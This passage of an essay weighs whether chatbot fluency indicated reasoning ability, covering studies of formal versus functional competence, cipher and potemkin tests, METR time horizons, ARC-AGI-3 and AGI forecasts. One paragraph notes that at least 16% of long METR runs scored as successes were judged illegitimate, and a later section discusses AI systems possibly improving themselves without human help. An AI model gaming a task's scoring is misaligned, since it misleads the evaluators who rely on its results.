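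This correlation doesn't prove that better prediction causes better reasoning, because larger models trained on more text tend to improve at both. Huang and colleagues also tested only base models, which have had no fine-tuning, and only on fairly short questions.

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. They were looking for a common factor across the tests, as psychologists have done with people for more than a century. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a single general factor accounted for much of this pattern. They left open whether the factor reflected something like intelligence or only how much the models had learned. The evidence is weaker than 591 independent models would provide, because many publicly available models are modified versions of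 the same few.

A general factor doesn't prove that a fluent chatbot is also good at reasoning. If three models scored 90, 94 and 98 on grammar and 20, 40 and 60 on reasoning, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, yet every model would be far better at grammar. The correlation helps somebody choose between models, but a person who has talked to only one of them can't use it to judge how well that model reasons.

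### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues gave the best-known description of this unevenness by distinguishing formal competence from functional competence. Formal competence is command of the rules and patterns of a language. It includes knowing that "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" needs "are", although the nearest noun is singular, and that people can say "a beautiful five days in New York" but not "a days". Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world. It draws on reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation as it develops, and understanding other people.

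They base the distinction on evidence that the human brain handles language and reasoning separately. In their view, people who overlook it commit one of two fallacies. The first is to assume that anything good at language must be good at thought, and they give ELIZA as an early example. The second is to assume that a system that is bad at thought must also be a bad model of language, a mistake they attribute to some critics of LLMs.

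They judged that the models of the time had nearly human formal competence in English, while their functional competence was patchy and improved less consistently as models grew. They took this as a sign that learning to predict words teaches formal competence but not necessarily functional competence. But they accepted that a model can learn a good deal of science, everyday knowledge and common sense from language, because people put so much of it into words. They thought it was an open question how much a model could learn this way.

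*Large Language Models* (2023) compares this distinction between formal and functional competence to Bender and Koller's between form and meaning. But researchers can test functional competence, and it has improved. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) note that intensive training after the prediction stage had markedly improved reasoning. They still found a clear gap in how easily models learn the two kinds of competence.

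They also tested whether LLMs handle formal and functional tasks in separate parts of the network, as the brain is supposed to. For each of five models and ten tasks, half formal and half functional, they looked for the circuit responsible, which is the smallest part of the network that can do the task with everything else disabled. Circuits for formal tasks shared few parts with circuits for functional tasks, but the formal circuits also shared few parts with one another, so there was no single "language network". The separation appeared only when the researchers used one task's circuit to do another task. Formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and functional circuits showed the reverse pattern. LLMs therefore resemble the brain only partly in this respect, so the brain is a doubtful guide to what they can't learn.

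### Traces of the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues used the task language models are trained on, predicting text, to work out what mistakes the models should make. They reasoned that a system adapted to predicting likely text should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They compared this to human back pain, which some biologists attribute to a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. They also expected models to do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones.

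"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks. One was to decode a message in which each letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13 places, a shift often used online. When the shift was 12, which is over 100 times rarer, it gave an equally fluent but wrong answer, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong when the numbers were changed to 7/5 and 31.

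In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model and task | When the answer was probable text | When it was improbable text |
|---|---|---|
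| GPT-4, decoding a cipher | 51% | 13% |
| GPT-4, reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| o1, decoding a cipher | 92% | 47% |

On the cipher, o1 did nearly as well with improbable answers as GPT-4 had done with probable ones. It also did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words about as accurately as from the first letters, though it needed many more tokens to do so. But o1 still did better when the answer was probable, and on harder versions of some tasks it again did better on the common task than on the rare one.

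The researchers chose tasks on which they expected models to fail, so the percentages don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. People also do better when the answer is a likely one. Somebody decoding a cipher by hand can guess the end of a sensible sentence but not of a random string of words. Still, a person who had properly learned to move letters 13 places would have little trouble moving them 12. The results are good evidence that GPT-4 had learned some procedures in a narrower form than its successes suggested, and that the training task helps to explain where it failed.

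The Yale Review describes a related weakness, which researchers at Apple found by adding irrelevant details to school mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average". Their size doesn't change the total, but details like this made several models do much worse. In most school problems every number is there for a reason, so a model that has learned this pattern will use the five in its calculation.

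### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Teachers often ask students to define a concept because a student who can do so can usually apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether the same holds for LLMs. They call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages of legend, if it answers every question in the keystone correctly but gets other questions about the concept wrong.

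They used definitions as the keystone and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise examples, produce examples, and edit a text to fit or not fit the concept. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, then failed to produce a rhyme where the scheme required one. When asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly answered that they didn't.

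The reported failure rates were 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no recognition questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate on those questions to make 1 equal to guesswork. The models answered about 28% of them incorrectly. The other two rates are unscaled, and 40% is a high error rate for models that had just given a correct definition.

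The study's main weakness is the lack of a human comparison group. The researchers give examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but students do memorise definitions they can't apply. Some of the judgements were also debatable, such as whether a post in an online forum showed a particular psychological bias. The researchers did check whether one definition was too weak a test by also requiring several correct classifications, but this improved performance on further questions only modestly.

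In another test, they asked each model for an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but the reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time. In a broader automatic test, models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them either correctly or with a deliberate mistake, and then graded the answers. Here o3-mini's grades were wrong more often than GPT-4o's (about 33% against 23%). Reasoning training had made the models more consistent about their own examples, but not better at everything that understanding a concept involves.

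### Whether the gaps remain in newer models

The models in the potemkin study were already old by 2026. The best recent evidence comes from *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on solving mathematics problems and grading solutions. Some solutions reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, because the researchers had shuffled the steps, removed a step, left out a necessary fact from the problem, or replaced the argument with a circular one.

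All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems. But o1 spotted only 25.2% of the faulty solutions with correct answers, GPT-5 spotted 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best at this, spotted 83.4%. A group of 195 people who worked on a set of the easier problems solved 80.8% of them on average and spotted 74.5% of the faulty solutions. People were therefore much worse than the models at solving problems, but they graded solutions almost as well as they solved problems.

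In many cases the models seem to have solved the problem themselves, seen that the answer matched, and then overlooked flaws in the reasoning. The researchers also studied four smaller models whose internal workings they could inspect. When they replaced the internal signals produced by a correct final answer with those from a wrong one, the models' verdict on the reasoning often changed. The researchers attribute this to reasoning training, which rewards models for reaching correct answers but not for judging arguments. If they are right, this gap comes less from next-token prediction than from the method developers used to improve on it.

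Not every case is clear-cut. In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The supposedly circular solution uses an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to conclude that there must be 20 trucks, and GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. The researchers object that the model credited the student with an equation that wasn't there. But the solution says, in pompous language, that 20 and its double make 60, so a generous human teacher might have passed it too. People also did little better than chance at noticing a missing step. The improvement from o1 to Claude Fable 5 matters more for forecasting than the exact size of any model's gap.

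In smaller studies, models fell back on what was familiar. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a problem set in an imaginary world with its own law of decay. None of the 15 attempts passed every part. Typically, a model stated the new law correctly but then used a formula from real physics to calculate the answer. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 mistook an unfamiliar game for the old arcade game *Breakout*. Newer models have since done far better on that set of games, so such mistakes are weak evidence of a permanent limit.

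*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found a comparable gap in social reasoning. Models could identify what a character believed but did not always use that belief to predict what the character would do. Some mistakes came from relying on facts the character couldn't have known. Giving the models examples with answers or training them further corrected some failures, and the researchers say the rest do not establish an intrinsic limit.

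Sutskever has since become more cautious. In a November 2025 interview, he said that these models "just generalize dramatically worse than people", according to The Yale Review. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) adds that he considered 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, in which progress came from making models bigger, and expected new research to matter more from 2026. This is consistent with what he said about the detective novel, because a network can learn a lot about the world from prediction and still perform badly when something changes, as the one trained on taxi journeys did.

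### How far the comparison with ELIZA goes

If someone had typed the sentence about the trophy into ELIZA, the DOCTOR script would have found the keyword "because" and printed IS THAT THE REAL REASON. This is a good reply for a therapist whether the trophy was too big or the suitcase was too small. The rule needs no information about trophies, suitcases or sizes, and ELIZA couldn't have acquired any through conversation because it didn't learn.

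An LLM gets a lower loss if it can tell which object is too large. The improvement is small, and the LLM may find a shortcut or learn something that works only in familiar cases. But training favours an internal model of the subject wherever one improves prediction. Li's experiment with Othello shows that a network can acquire such a model this way, so ELIZA is a poor guide to what language models can learn.

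The comparison with ELIZA remains a better guide to how people read LLMs' replies than to what LLMs have learned. Someone who sees GPT-4o explain a rhyme scheme clearly will assume that it can also write one, just as Weizenbaum's users assumed that the therapist had a reason for asking about boats. Such assumptions were always wrong about ELIZA but are often right about LLMs, which makes the exceptions harder to notice. Vannacci argues that a chatbot's known mechanism explains its behaviour without any need for understanding. This works well for ELIZA, because anyone can read the script and see that it contains no rule about size. But knowing that an LLM predicts tokens doesn't reveal what it has learned in order to predict them, so people have to test it to find out.

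## How other abilities developed after chatbots became fluent

In March 2023 GPT-4 could talk about almost anything, but it could finish only very short pieces of work on its own. People can't work out how long a task a model can complete just by chatting with it. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, has estimated that GPT-4 had an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person three and a half minutes. When METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview three years later, the figure was at least 16 hours.

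### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The curve has this form:

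P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. METR also reports the task length at which the chance is 80%, which is always shorter than h. If b were 1, for example, that length would be a quarter of h.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people. It's also an average over tasks that differ a lot. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

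The people whose completion times were used to measure the tasks were new to each one, like freelancers on their first day. An employee who knew the project would be faster, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### From half a minute to 16 hours

The figure for GPT-4 comes from METR's January 2026 table. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures for the other models, except Claude Mythos Preview.

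| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Released 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | Released December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon grew at least 270-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview. That is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four to five months.

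The individual figures are less reliable than the trend. In January 2026 METR (2026) increased its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model hadn't changed. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, which keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026).

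The tasks also became too easy for the best models. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. Metavert also reports that, on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

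Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are contrived, that its human sample is small and biased, and that the results are almost no help in predicting whether AI will replace workers. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects measuring a model by how long people take to solve a problem.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested that idea on METR's own data from 228 tasks and 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Elsewhere the two rise together fairly steadily, so Marcus's objection is only partly right. But going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was at the bottom of the easier range, and about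 three of the eight doublings since then fall within it. Ability therefore probably grew less than "270-fold" suggests, although the five doublings beyond 30 minutes are harder to discount.

### Learning unfamiliar games

Software developers write at length about the kind of work in METR's tasks, so models have had a great deal of relevant text to learn from. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation tries to test AI systems on tasks for which they have had little relevant text. Its first two sets of puzzles were static, but ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the third, ARC-AGI-3, as challenging AI systems to "adapt on the fly to novel interactive environments". ARC-AGI-3 consists of small two-dimensional games in which the player has to discover what to do.

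People can solve all of the games in ARC-AGI-3. When it came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% by ARC Prize's revised figures, though it could converse fluently and complete many software tasks that take people hours. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, at a cost of $26,000.

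The 62.7% score is the fairest for comparing models because ARC Prize used its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game and lets it keep notes. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI was created. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's reply that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI, because the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

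Both scores matter for a forecast. The March score of 0.50% was a poor guide to what language models would do six months later, although at the time it looked like good evidence that they couldn't cope with anything really new.

### Where the gains came from

Much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning, further training that rewards a model for correct answers. It works best where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. The fine-tuning that made ChatGPT pleasant to talk to relied on people's ratings of its replies, whereas the results of automated code tests don't depend on how friendly the model sounds.

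Models also gained from writing out their reasoning and using tools. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT). It found that models such as GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and that this had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. At that rate it would have grown eightfold in three years, compared with at least 270-fold for models that could reason in writing and use tools. The comparison is crude because the questions were different from METR's tasks, but it suggests that models improved far more at working through a problem than at answering immediately.

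Direct answering has since improved as well. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's time horizon without chain of thought is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same team had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that the figure could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

The harness alone can make a large difference. In July 2026 OpenAI found that two settings tripled the ARC-AGI-3 score of its GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's earlier reasoning, and the other compressed its record of the game when the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model solved all six levels of one game. No leading model had got past the first level of that game with the official harness.

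We can't calculate each cause's share of the gain from these results, because reinforcement learning also teaches a model to reason at length and use its tools. But better conversation explains little of the gain. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about equally well in Jones and Bergen's 2024 Turing test, yet GPT-4's time horizon was about seven times as long.

The training that made chatbots fluent was also useful groundwork for the later abilities. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one, and a model that has learned to predict text can write plausible attempts from the start. But nobody could have judged from the fluency how much more work was needed.

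### Work that is harder to check

In November 2026 METR published new measurements using longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that progress on some abilities was still exponential, but that models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks produce fluent text, which might well have impressed a casual reader.

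In the same week, OpenAI published figures from its own research work. Its agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, finished more of the work without human help in October than in March.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

AI agents' success rates varied widely with the type of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure. All four figures are OpenAI's own estimates.

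These agents succeeded on fewer than 50% of tasks that take two to four hours, although METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for a model from the spring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes the gap as evidence that well-known forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and says the gap is growing. He is right that METR's hours are not equivalent to hours of ordinary office work. METR gives the same warning, and has found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. But the success rate on OpenAI's longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so the benchmarks correctly showed rapid improvement, even though they overstated how much real work the models could do.

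### What fluency did and didn't indicate

Someone who concluded in 2023 that GPT-4 was nearly as capable as it sounded was badly wrong. It could have done very little of a day's programming on its own. GPT-3.5 already sounded fluent with a time horizon of half a minute, so fluency was almost no guide to how much ability was still missing.

People who expected fast progress across many abilities were closer to what happened than people who thought the fluency was empty and would lead nowhere. METR found that time horizons grew at similar rates in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. The best-documented gains are in software and mathematics.

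Even people who follow the measurements closely have guessed too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative, because the leading estimate had risen from about 5 hours to 12.

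Other predictions have overestimated AI progress. In her Yale Review essay, Melanie Mitchell recalls that in January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought models might be 6 to 12 months from doing everything software engineers do. OpenAI's October figures make that look too early. Mitchell also cites Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would outdo radiologists within five years, but there is now a shortage of radiologists. Fluent chatbots didn't exist in 2016, so they can't have influenced Hinton's prediction.

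### The dispute in *Nature*

In February 2026 Chen, Belkin and colleagues, the four San Diego academics mentioned earlier, argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that AGI is already here. They rely on inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that nobody looks inside other people's heads to check for understanding, and that "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving". They think the same should go for machines.

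They sort the evidence into three levels, which Johnson describes. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy, which includes GPT-4.5's Turing test result. The next is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in mathematical olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say the best models meet the first two levels, and that we credit most people with general intelligence on weaker evidence.

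The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that such an inference has to use everything we know, including how a thing was made. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple was grown, but a glance is no longer enough if the shopper knows that people have put a lot of effort into making imitation apples. This restates the point about Bayes' rule, and it is a strong objection to using conversation as evidence. It has less force against a correct solution to a new olympiad problem, because the solution is correct no matter who or what found it. Maudlin, however, would not accept any output as sufficient proof.

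The four also answer several objections, some more convincingly than others. One objection is that models need far more examples than children do. The four reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. That's true of chess, but someone starting an unfamiliar job has to learn it from a few examples, so slow learning would be a serious handicap. The four concede that models don't set their own goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which only answered questions. An oracle might deserve to be called intelligent, but the forecast that machines will run companies requires them to do more than answer questions. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophy blog post, objects that the four switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two terms meant the same thing.

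Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that good test results are not the same as flexible intelligence. In a 1964 experiment they cite, pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason abstractly. They also describe a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when there was little evidence, people withheld judgment while the models still gave confident verdicts.

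Both examples show that one kind of success can mislead. Behaviour can still be useful evidence, because researchers in the news study found the difference between people and models by examining more of their behaviour. The right response seems to be a wider range of tests.

Some of the reply's other evidence has aged quickly. It says that models struggle with long tasks and unfamiliar situations, but METR's time horizons and ARC-AGI-3 scores both rose a lot within months. Its studies of how many workplace tasks AI can do date from 2023. It plays down mathematical proofs by AI, arguing that some of the problems were merely obscure. In late November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A newsletter isn't enough to establish such a result, but if the proof holds, it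 can't be dismissed as the solution to an obscure problem.

Vannacci objects that we can't compare people and language models as two black boxes, because only the models have a known mechanism that explains their behaviour. He would accept AGI only if a system did something that this mechanism could not fully explain.

He is right that some of what we know about models, such as what they trained on, should affect how we read their answers. But his standard looks impossible to meet, because a machine's mechanism produces everything it does. If neuroscientists one day explained everything a person does by the activity of brain cells, we would not decide that the person had never been intelligent.

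Salvaggio makes the best argument against relying on conversation. Engineers build language models to produce the outward signs of thought, so it is circular to test the models by looking for those signs. But he concedes that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

His exception shows how little of the case for AGI still depends on conversation. Chen and colleagues could drop their lowest level of evidence, which includes the Turing test, and their argument would hardly change. The rest of it depends on whether expert-level test results show general ability or only ability at tests, and impressive conversation doesn't help decide that.

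### Mitchell's jagged intelligence

Mitchell uses the term "jagged intelligence" for this pattern of excellent results on some problems and surprising failures on similar ones. A person who can accurately summarise a real book will notice if asked to summarise one that doesn't exist, but a chatbot may confidently summarise either. She thinks the failures result from how the models learn. People explore the world, try things out and care about the results, whereas a language model starts by passively predicting text.

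She is also doubtful about most of the tests, because they usually count correct answers without checking whether a model would still be right if someone reworded the question, or whether it was right for the wrong reason. In one case from 2018, a network trained to recognise skin cancer had learned to associate a ruler in the photograph with cancer, because doctors often measure the growths that worry them. And she thinks a job is more than a list of separate tasks, so a model could do well on every task and still be unable to do the job.

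Chatbots are no longer always better at language than at other tasks. In 2022 they were far better at prose than at mathematics, but in the same newsletter that reported the Riemann proof, Mowshowitz called AI "remarkably bad" at writing. A reader who judges a model by its essays might now underrate it.

Mitchell says people treat chatbots as individual minds partly because chatbots reply fluently and use "I", and partly because of the name "artificial intelligence". She finds it more helpful to see chatbots as a technology that, like a library or the printing press, gives people access to what others have written. This comparison fits a chatbot that answers questions better than an agent that learns a game no one has written about.

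Her account doesn't establish when AGI will arrive. If AGI means matching people at everything, it will arrive only when AI's weakest abilities reach human level, and those are the hardest to forecast. Performance on ARC-AGI-3 was among the weakest in March 2026 but no longer was by September.

### How far apart the forecasts are

The argument for short timelines now rests mainly on AI's contribution to AI research. On 5 November METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that the report moved many people towards shorter timelines.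 He says that, by a naive extrapolation, AI systems could be improving themselves without human help in less than a year.

Impressions and measurements differed here too. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the 1.9-fold speed-up in the scores. The two figures cover different periods, and faster work doesn't help much if experiments still take as long to run. People may also overestimate how much a capable assistant helps them.

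The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, got much later dates in April and May 2026. If AGI arrives before 2100, its median expert expected it in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047. The panel gave a median chance of 80% that AGI would arrive before 2100. The expert figures therefore imply a chance of roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5) that AGI will exist by 2050, so the median date without that condition would be later.

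Part of the gap comes from how AGI is defined. The institute's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single weakness could delay it for years. Metaculus's harder question, for which the forecast is October 2032, requires a fixed list of demonstrations. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The experts answered before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report on Anthropic came out.
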